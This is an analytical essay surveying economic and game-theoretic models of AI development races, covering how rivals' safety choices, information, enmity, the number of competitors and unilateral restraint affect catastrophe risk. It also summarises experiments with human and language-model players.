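An organisation may be careless by nature, but it may also be careless because a competitor is close behind it, and then its level of care will change when a competitor drops out. People who argue against restraint usually treat carelessness as a trait of the organisation, including when the Soviet army ran its anthrax plant without a filter and when Z.ai published a model whose safeguards could be bypassed with simple techniques. A race model is a mathematical game in which competitors trade safety against speed and each one's best choice depends on the others'. Much of the later work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

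### How the model works

In the model, n teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, whatever precautions the losers took. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

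A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ sets how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of full safety. If µ is 5, many leads are too large to close this way.

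### How safe the leader can be

The model is easiest to solve when every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the runner-up d, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it. Or it can undercut the leader. Since it starts d behind, it has to set its own safety just below s − d. It then wins, and its AI is safe with probability s − d, which is also what winning is worth to it. Undercutting pays when:

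s − d > (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s > d/e

The leader can therefore be safe up to d/e before the runner-up prefers to undercut it. If d is at least e, the leader can be completely safe. Teams further back would have to give up even more safety to win, so they are no additional threat. This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give and the version in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which writes out the payoffs in full.

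d/e is only the upper limit on the leader's precautions. A runner-up that expects to lose gains nothing from its own precautions, and if it drops them all, the leader must reduce its own to d to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues make the more hopeful assumption that the leader stays at the upper limit. When e is 1, the upper and lower limits are the same.

The e in this result is how much the runner-up would mind losing, because the runner-up decides whether to undercut the leader. How much the leader would mind losing doesn't affect the result, so a leader can be more careful if its closest rival doesn't much mind seeing it win.

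The average lead in a race of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so for µ no larger than e the average risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). If µ and e are both 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. These figures help show what raises and lowers the risk, but they are not forecasts, because nobody knows how a unit of real capability compares with a unit of real safety.

### Enmity, information and the number of teams

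Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. In the public setting, everyone knows everything. In another, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all the teams choose the same safety level. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would win one race in n without the cut, and in those races the cut only adds risk. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en).

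In the third setting each team knows only its own capability. The equilibrium safety level is then c/(e(n − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. The table gives the average risk of disaster in each setting when µ is 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
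| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Bova and colleagues use the model to study one way of lowering it, a windfall clause, under which the winner gives a share of its profits to good causes, so a team has less to lose if a rival wins. If the teams pledge half the profits and value the donations as highly as their own earnings, effective enmity halves and a leader can be twice as safe. But the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one firm cannot adopt it alone.

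In the model, ignorance of every team's capability is always safest, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Without that knowledge, a team can't tell when a rival is close enough to be worth undercutting on safety. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on enmity, as the table shows, and on how much luck affects the outcome. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the model so that a higher score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. Public knowledge is then more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead almost settles the race. Otherwise it helps on balance, because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less hard.

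Adding teams raises the risk both when capabilities are public and when nobody knows them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which adding firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed.

The exception is the private setting, where extra teams can lower the risk. If µ is high, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a third team also lowers the risk slightly at low µ when e is below one seventh, although they write that extra teams "certainly" make things worse at low µ. With e at 0.1 and µ at 1, for example, the risk falls from 39.4% to 37.5%.

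### When the leader withdraws

Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, everyone knows this, and e is 1. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it wins with safety 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If it withdraws out of concern about that risk, the team at 0.7 takes the lead with an advantage of only 0.1, so it wins with safety 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

If there were only two teams and the leader withdrew, the other would have nobody to outrun, so it would take every precaution and the risk would fall from 80% to zero.

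| Capabilities | e = 1, leader stays | e = 1, leader withdraws | e = 0.5, leader stays | e = 0.5, leader withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 80% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 90% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 80% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

In the second row, the leader's withdrawal lowers the risk even with three teams, because the new leader is much further ahead of its closest rival than the old one was. The first two rows are equally typical, because when capabilities are spread evenly at random, the gap between first and second is as likely to be smaller than the gap between second and third as it is to be larger. In a race of three or more teams, the leader's withdrawal is therefore as likely to lower the risk as to raise it, and the average risk stays the same.

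The effect of a withdrawal depends on which team leaves. If the runner-up leaves, the leader's advantage grows and the risk falls, while the departure of a team further back changes nothing. A leader can raise the risk by leaving. Averaged over all three possible departures, though, going from three teams to two lowers the risk, from 75% to 67% when µ and e are both 1.

The harm also depends on the teams knowing each other's capabilities. If each knew only its own, the leader at 0.9 would choose safety 0.3. After the leader left the race, the team at 0.7 would know only that it had one rival instead of two, and would choose 0.35. The risk would fall from 70% to 65%. Frontier AI is probably closer to the case where teams know each other's capabilities, since outsiders test every released model, but some information stays private because companies also have unreleased models.

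A leader that minds losing only moderately can prefer to quit, provided the race would be much safer without it. With e at 0.5 and one rival, staying is worth 0.4 to the leader (its chance of a safe win) and leaving is worth 0.5 (half the value of a rival's certain safe win). Leaving can also be better with three teams. If their capabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and e is still 0.5, staying is worth 0.2 to the leader and leaving is worth 0.4. With e at 1, the leader never prefers to leave, because a rival's safe win is worth nothing to it.

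### Where the carelessness comes from

All teams in this model want equally to avoid disaster, and they differ only in capability. The team with capability 0.7 chooses a safety level of 0.1 when a rival at 0.6 is behind it, and full safety when it is alone. A rival's carelessness is therefore partly a result of the race, and a team that cites it as a reason to keep racing may be helping to cause it.

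The usual argument has to assume that the rival would be careless even without competition, and the two-team example shows how careless. The safety level is 0.2 while both teams race, so the leader's withdrawal backfires only if the other team would still choose a level below 0.2 with nobody left to race. Some organisations might, since the missing filter at Sverdlovsk looks like ordinary negligence rather than an attempt to get ahead of anyone. But there is very little evidence of how AI companies behave when they are under no pressure. The panel that gave Z.ai and Meta a D was grading companies in the middle of a race.

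The model probably makes a lone team look more careful than a real one would be. In the model, the only drawback of precautions is that they can lose a team the race, so a team without rivals has no reason to skimp on them. Real precautions also cost money and delay sales. The model also fixes capabilities in advance, so it can't describe a country whose lead of some months shrinks while it pauses, or a hazard that all the competitors face for as long as they race, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and other newer work take up.

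### Carelessness that spreads by imitation

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model work out their best choices exactly, while those in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) copy whoever seems to be doing well. The race has a fixed number of steps. In each round, a team can develop safely, moving one step at some cost, or unsafely, moving v steps (v > 1) at no cost. Teams earn a little each round from their products so far, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A team that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing in that round.

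Han and colleagues simulated 100 players who were always safe, always unsafe or conditional. A conditional player starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move. When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two safe teams share the prize. Two unsafe teams also share it, but they reach it v times sooner, so per round it is worth v times as much, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − p. Both are better off safe if:

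1 > v × (1 − p), which is the same as p > 1 − 1/v

But safe play spreads only if it also earns more against safe and unsafe opponents combined. A safe team earns half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of ½. An unsafe team earns the whole prize against a safe team and half against an unsafe one, with both amounts multiplied by v × (1 − p), for a total of 1½ × v × (1 − p). Safe play therefore earns more only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

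If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, yet unsafe development takes over. Below 33%, faster progress is worth the risk in the model. With more than two teams, the upper threshold rises because it is more likely that at least one team is unsafe, and that team wins. For the same reason, having many rivals makes it more likely that at least one will step in.

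In a short race, a team that is careful on its own loses the prize, so other teams don't copy it. This is the reverse of Glover's spiral of refusals. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize, safe and conditional players take over and unsafe ones mostly die out. Han and colleagues also find that in a long race with a small risk, too much caution can leave society worse off. This result depends on the setback doing little harm beyond the race, so it doesn't apply to a danger of extinction.

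### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race online. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Players in each pair acted as companies racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point; if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

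The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner might then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers ran no such risk. The table shows what a player could expect to earn by making the same choice every time.

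| Pair | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe, each player | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe, each player | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One of each, the Safe player | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One of each, the Unsafe player | 109 | 49 | 12 |

At 60%, the better choice depends on the rival. Against someone who always plays Safe, playing Safe earns 59 and playing Unsafe earns 49. Against someone who always plays Unsafe, playing Safe earns 5 and playing Unsafe earns 27.

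Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held up. They expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour, and it did not. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a fairly small difference from the other two groups (about a third of a standard deviation).

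In an analysis the researchers had not planned, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. This supports the idea that care and carelessness both spread between rivals, which matters for the backfire test because the test holds rivals' care fixed. But in the analysis they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect is half as large and just misses statistical significance.

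The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048), and only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among players whose own last choice was Unsafe, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again, partly because players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead. If falling behind does make rivals reckless, a leader that slows down would make them more careful by letting them catch up. But in the 2013 model a shorter lead makes the leader less safe, so the two effects work against each other.

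The experiment shows that people will match a reckless rival even when recklessness will probably cost them their winnings. It can't show that competition made them reckless, because there was no comparison group without rivals. It also doesn't test whether players would withdraw, since nobody could. The danger fell only on the winner, so players could avoid it by losing, but losing an AI race wouldn't protect a state from a catastrophe. Governments deciding over months, with advisers, spies and treaties, may also behave quite differently from strangers playing for £2.

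The researchers also tested the evolutionary approach against their data, adding a fourth strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies its opponent. When players reliably copy success, the model predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time as the maximum risk rises. Participants actually played Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model fits these rates well only if its players copy success barely more often than chance, so it explains rather little.

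### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put language models into the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They ran two-player races using seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 60 players per model and the same payoffs and three levels of risk. They compared the models with the 340 people who finished Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

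Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54% was close to that of people, but people responded mainly to the rival's last move, and GPT-5.4-nano hardly did. Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to its rival, as people did, but chose Unsafe much less often. Individual people varied far more than separate runs of any one model.

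Pham and colleagues also ran two of the models in 180 races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the number of players rose, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither showed the steady rise with more competitors that the race models suggest. This is only weak evidence against the race models, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), as the experiment with people would suggest. When the instructions described its executive as fond of risk, it took more risks when leading than when last.

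It is also unclear how well such players understand the game. The researchers tested a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time. Stronger models would presumably do better, but the study did not test them the same way.

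These results provide very little evidence about how states would behave. A language model has no territory or voters to protect, and its caution in the game depended heavily on a sentence in its instructions. When the researchers changed the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most daring, the rate of Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured taste for risk, by contrast, had almost no connection with how they played. If someone used such models to simulate an AI race between governments, the instructions they wrote would determine much of the result.

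## One laboratory slows down while its rivals race

In 2026, several economists tried to calculate how fast a company would build AI after a competitor slowed down, which the experiments don't show. In their models, unlike the 2013 one, competitors choose how fast to move, and the danger builds up while they race.

### Two reasons to hurry

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three laboratories competing during a takeoff period in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The takeoff starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into research on stronger models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

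Gan models the risk that a laboratory loses control of its AI as a hazard, a monthly rate that adds up over time. A rate of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Some of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use and accumulates every month. The rest comes from each step up in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers both. A laboratory that slows down therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but spends longer there. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the total hazard by more than the extra exposure raises it. He calls the net reduction from one more month of delay "the value of a month".

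A catastrophe in any laboratory destroys the value of all three, and each contributes a third of the hazard when they move at the same speed. A laboratory that delays alone therefore gets only a third of the benefit of a joint delay. It also earns its money a month later, a loss Gan puts at 0.25%, and is less likely to win the commercial prize for industry leadership. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a month's delay cuts a one-in-three chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That reduces the laboratory's expected value by about 2.5%.

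Together these come to 2.75% a month. Since the laboratory gets only a third of the benefit, it accepts a month's delay only if the value of a month is at least three times that, or about 8.3%. For N laboratories the condition is:

value of a month ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

r is the 0.25% of value lost per month of waiting, κ (0.075) measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π, which Gan sets at one half, is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%.

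If a common rule slowed all three laboratories equally, none would fall behind the others, and each month of delay would bring its full benefit. The laboratories as a group would then gain from any delay worth more than 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

| Situation | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
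| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 69-month takeoff is the best pace for the laboratories' own value. It leaves out what everyone else would lose by waiting almost six years, so it is an extreme benchmark. The version with at most a year's delay is probably closer to what a government would impose.

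Gan assumed that laboratories would race at 50% and worked out how strong the contest for the prize would have to be to produce that figure, so the model doesn't predict it. The share of the danger he can attribute to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. If speed stops helping anyone to win, risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. But if he first makes each laboratory count all the hazard it causes, risk falls to 33% with the contest still on, and only 39% of the reduction is left to attribute to the contest. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it causes gives three times the weight to every gain from speed.

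### When one laboratory all but stops

Suppose one laboratory adopts the common-rule pace alone, cutting research to 0.06% of its computing power. Its two rivals respond by cutting their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same pace would bring if all three laboratories had to follow it. Milder restraint by one laboratory achieves about the same share.

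| Research share of the laboratory that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three slow | Share of the joint reduction it achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

This is little benefit for giving up the race, but the restraint doesn't backfire. The rivals take up none of the research that the first laboratory drops, and they drop some of their own.

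Most of the improvement, however, comes from the first laboratory stopping, which nearly eliminates its third of the hazard. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, risk would still have fallen to about 61%. Their slowing down lowers it by only four more percentage points.

The rivals' response could also go the other way. When a competitor drops back, a laboratory's chance of winning goes up, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, and each further point of probability is a smaller addition to what it already expects. Both are reasons to slow down. But its contest with the remaining competitor is now closer to even, and a head start changes the odds most when they are close to even, which is a reason to speed up. Gan finds that a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if:

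prize ÷ each laboratory's other value > N × (N − 2)

When one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large enough relative to a laboratory's other value, meaning what it is worth at the end whether or not it wins. If the ratio of prize to other value is below a threshold, they speed up. With two laboratories the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. The threshold rises to 3 with three laboratories, 8 with four and 15 with five, so a large industry needs a very large prize before one company's slight restraint leads the others to slow down.

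Gan's prize is worth three times a laboratory's other value, the point at which rivals switch from speeding up to slowing down in response to a tiny slowdown by one laboratory. At that point, a tiny slowdown has no effect on the other two. A large one still makes them slow down, because with a prize of this size a laboratory gains most from speed when its odds of winning are one in three, and any change in those odds weakens the incentive. By the same formulas, if one of the three stopped altogether, the other two would speed up only if the prize were worth less than a laboratory's other value. So when the prize is worth between one and three times that value, rivals speed up if one laboratory slows down slightly but slow down if it stops.

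It would be very hard to find out which case applies to real companies, because the speed at which laboratories race reveals only the product of κ and π. A small prize that depends heavily on timing produces the same race as a large prize that depends less on timing, but the two can lead to opposite responses to restraint.

A laboratory can also become safer without slowing down, by moving computing power from its customers to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates the effect for a single laboratory in the same takeoff. If the laboratory uses more computing power for safety, mostly early on, and its customers receive 11.5% less service over the takeoff, risk falls from 75% to 51% and new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If one of three laboratories did this, its rivals would have no reason to change anything, and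 total risk would fall to about 69%. That is a third of the reduction it would achieve by nearly stopping, but it would lose no ground in research. It would lose revenue, which Gan's three-laboratory model leaves out.

A promise by all three laboratories to adopt the common pace wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again. In the model, they reach that pace only if a rule binds them all or if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. Immediate publication prevents any laboratory from getting ahead, and each one's research then adds to a danger they all share in full. Real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign competitors.

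### More competitors, or fewer

Adding laboratories to Gan's model raises the hurdle for each of them, from 5.0% a month with two laboratories to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Each laboratory is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and has more competitors to take the prize from. With four laboratories, research reaches its ceiling of 95% of computing power, since the other 5% is reserved for safety.

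This assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, competitive pressure peaks at three laboratories, and laboratories may do less research as more of them join. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five, because something can go wrong in more places.

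These calculations assume that a new laboratory brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead model a fixed pool of resources, and find that dividing it among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom. By this result, if a company closed and its competitors hired its staff and rented its data centres, the industry would slow down and become safer, because the same resources would be in fewer hands. Yet the substitution share would look like 1, which would make restraint seem futile.

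They also find that firms expect to gain from building human-level AI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though they expect to lose by it. Dziuda, one of the three, explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe caused by rivals would hit a firm even if it had stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AI arrive sooner. Below the critical size, it can also make AI safer, because developers then have enough for safety as well as speed, but above that size the effect on safety reverses.

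According to the same article, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly should expect its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Gan's condition on the size of the prize makes this less certain. In both models the commitment has to be believable, which may be difficult for a company that could quietly speed up again at any time.

### Relying on a rival's fear

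In Gan's model, each laboratory picks a pace and keeps to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and each can watch what the other does. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what is safe. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its probability rises or stays the same as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by less, with its rival's.

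To use invented figures, suppose a year at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 50% and lowers its rival's by 45%, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If both race, each gains 5% a year on balance. If both keep to the safe pace, each gains 2.5%. Racing together therefore adds 2.5% a year, and if the danger is lower than this, racing is worth the risk to both firms and mutual restraint can't last.

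At the other end, consider a firm whose rival races no matter what. If the firm slows to the safe pace, it gives up half of its own 50%, or 25% a year. When the danger is above 25%, a leading firm would rather ease off for a while even against such a rival, so a race in which both always go flat out is no longer an equilibrium. The only one of the two patterns left is restraint. The firm behind races to catch up while the leader waits near the safe limit, and once they are level they advance together as fast as safety does. (If they start too far beyond that limit, waiting for safety costs too much and they race anyway.)

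Between 2.5% and 25% a year, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and which one the same two firms choose depends on what each expects of the other. Both would prefer restraint, but one firm can't bring it about just by slowing down, because a rival that expects a race will take the lead and keep it. In one such example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down against a determined racer ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A company with even a modest concern for the rest of the world might accept so small a loss.

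Restraint can last under a wider range of conditions when safety research is faster, the danger is higher, or firms are more patient. But when danger rises in proportion to how far firms have gone beyond what is safe, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

A firm can pause even without a promise from its rival, because a disaster would hurt the rival too. Suppose two firms are level at the limit of what is safe, and one stops. The other could push past that limit, but a disaster would end its own profits. It can instead wait for safety to advance and then move ahead at the safe pace. The firm that stopped loses the lead for a time, but its rival's interest in surviving protects it from the risk. Fudenberg and Koh apply this reasoning backwards from later moments to earlier ones to derive a minimum payoff that each firm can secure in any equilibrium,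 and from that a limit on how likely disaster can be by any given date.

This is the best theoretical reason for a company to pause alone, but it holds only under strict conditions. Safety has to advance more than half as fast as the firms do at top speed, and the firms must discount future profits faster than their own progress can increase them. Companies whose sales multiply from year to year probably don't meet the second condition. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to everyone else.

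### What rivals can hide

In the game so far, both firms can see each other's progress, but real companies often use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. In a variant of the game, a new model becomes public, starts to earn money and adds to the danger only after a fixed delay. Two firms could still keep to the safe pace if each threatened to race forever once it caught the other going faster. But a firm that cheats can now build up a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead after the rival starts to race.

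With the invented figures above, and firms that discount future profits at 10% a year, the threat works if the danger is 5% a year and models stay hidden for no more than about 16 months. If the danger is 3% a year, the limit drops to three and a half months. Below 2.5%, the threat fails even with the shortest delay. Above 25%, concealment doesn't matter, because keeping to the safe pace is in a firm's interest whatever its rival is hiding. Restraint is therefore most fragile when the danger is real but moderate.

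Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, follow their internal work. Each company that wants to cooperate would benefit, because its restraint would be easier to believe.

### If a rival is careless

In Gan's model, every laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety and learns equally fast from it, so no rival is less careful than the one that slows down. The model can be extended to include a less careful rival.

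The rivals' carelessness alone doesn't make restraint backfire here. Suppose each rival creates three times as much hazard as the first laboratory and stays at 50% whatever the first one does. The chance of catastrophe is 96% if the first laboratory races and 94% if it almost stops. Its restraint does very little good, but no harm, because the rivals were already endangering everyone.

Restraint backfires only if the rivals also speed up a great deal. If they were as careful as the first laboratory and responded in the worst possible way, going from 50% to the 95% ceiling, risk would still fall from 75% to 68%. Even with that response, restraint would raise the risk only if the rivals were more than about 2.2 times as dangerous as the laboratory that stopped.

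A careless rival might be less inclined to slow down, though. A laboratory slows down when waiting improves safety enough, and one that learns little while it waits has less to gain. If all three laboratories learned a quarter less from safety research than Gan assumes, they would race at the 95% ceiling and the risk would be 89%. A rival at that ceiling might not respond to restraint at all.

These results depend on each laboratory adding its own hazard to the total. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, only the most advanced firm creates danger. On that assumption, when one of three equally advanced laboratories stops, the danger remains until the others slow down. If Gan's two rivals still cut research to 35%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 71%, not 57%. If the firm that stopped had been a careful leader, its rival would take the lead, and total risk would depend on how careful that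 rival was. Companies describe this situation when they argue against ceding the frontier.

The better assumption depends on the kind of catastrophe. If an AI can escape control in any laboratory that reaches a certain level, every laboratory at that level adds to the danger, as in Gan's model. If the danger comes from crossing an unknown threshold for the first time, only the leading laboratory matters. For people who worry about both, Gan's figures suggest an answer between 57% and 71%, assuming rivals are equally careful.

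The argument that a firm can rely on its competitor's fear is weakest when the competitor is careless. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that may each suspect the other will never stop, whatever the danger. A firm that stops cannot start again, and both would rather stop as long as the other did. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster comes. If it is high, two reasonable firms almost never race forever.

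Two sensible companies will race to the end if each thinks the other is probably fanatical, so a leader who keeps insisting that competitors will never stop makes restraint harder to achieve, even if he sincerely believes it. Being able to see quickly whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. With moderate trust, faster detection can make an early stop impossible, though still faster detection can make it possible again.

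### How far the results depend on the inputs

Gan took his main figures (18 months, a 75% risk and three companies) from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. He also tried a 25% risk at full speed. In that case, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 1.7%, still about seven times the reduction required under a common rule. The common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 44% of the difference, averaged over the two orders of calculation, down from 65% with the main figures.

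If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, laboratories would put more than half their computing power into research even if speed did nothing to help them win, because they are impatient and count only a third of the danger. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, although those aren't estimates for a takeoff at full speed. If the risk at full speed is in that range, removing the prize for winning would do little to slow anyone, and a common rule would also remove much less danger.

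If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, 50% is never the best choice, however strong the contest. Gan finds that, with the contest as strong as before, laboratories race at the 95% ceiling when the takeoff would last 9 or 12 months. When it would last 36 months, they settle at 33%, and the risk is still 66%.

In all these cases, racing laboratories go faster than a common rule would allow. This result requires only that slowing down improves safety more when laboratories are moving faster, which is plausible but not guaranteed. If extra time did not improve safety, delay would only add months of exposure, and neither a racing laboratory nor a common rule would slow anything down.

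In the model, putting more computing power into safety is no substitute for slowing down. If all three laboratories raised safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, they would also raise research's share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore doubts that the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026 would slow anyone down.

The results for one laboratory's restraint are less secure than the comparison between racing and a common rule, because Gan calculates them only for the 75% case, with a prize on the dividing line. He also assumes that laboratories learn nothing from one another unless they all publish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops this assumption for a pair of countries. If rivals learn from the laboratory that stops, they would lose a source of progress and go more slowly than 35% of their computing power suggests.

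## One country pauses while a rival is months behind

A country that leads in AI could pause for longer than its lead suggests, because some of its rival's progress comes from the leader. Companies that are behind can copy published methods, steal unpublished ones, or train their models on the answers of better models (distillation). Progress made in these ways is called diffusion. Once the leader pauses, its rival gradually runs out of things to learn from it.

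Gan uses this in a two-country model, from November 2026, to work out how long one government could hold back its own companies, and which ways of doing so would make the world safer. Each country has a single AI programme. At full speed, the leader's takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, as in his model of three laboratories. The follower is six months behind, always goes at full speed, and builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate.

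### How long a lead lasts

Six months is the leader's raw lead. The catch-up time is how many months the follower needs to draw level if the leader stops.

Call the follower's speed from its own research a, and the capability gap when the leader stops G. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left each month, δ, so it slows down as the gap narrows, while the follower's own research continues at a. Gan shows that the follower then draws level after:

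catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G / a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is how much the follower gains from diffusion, compared with its own research, at the moment the leader stops.

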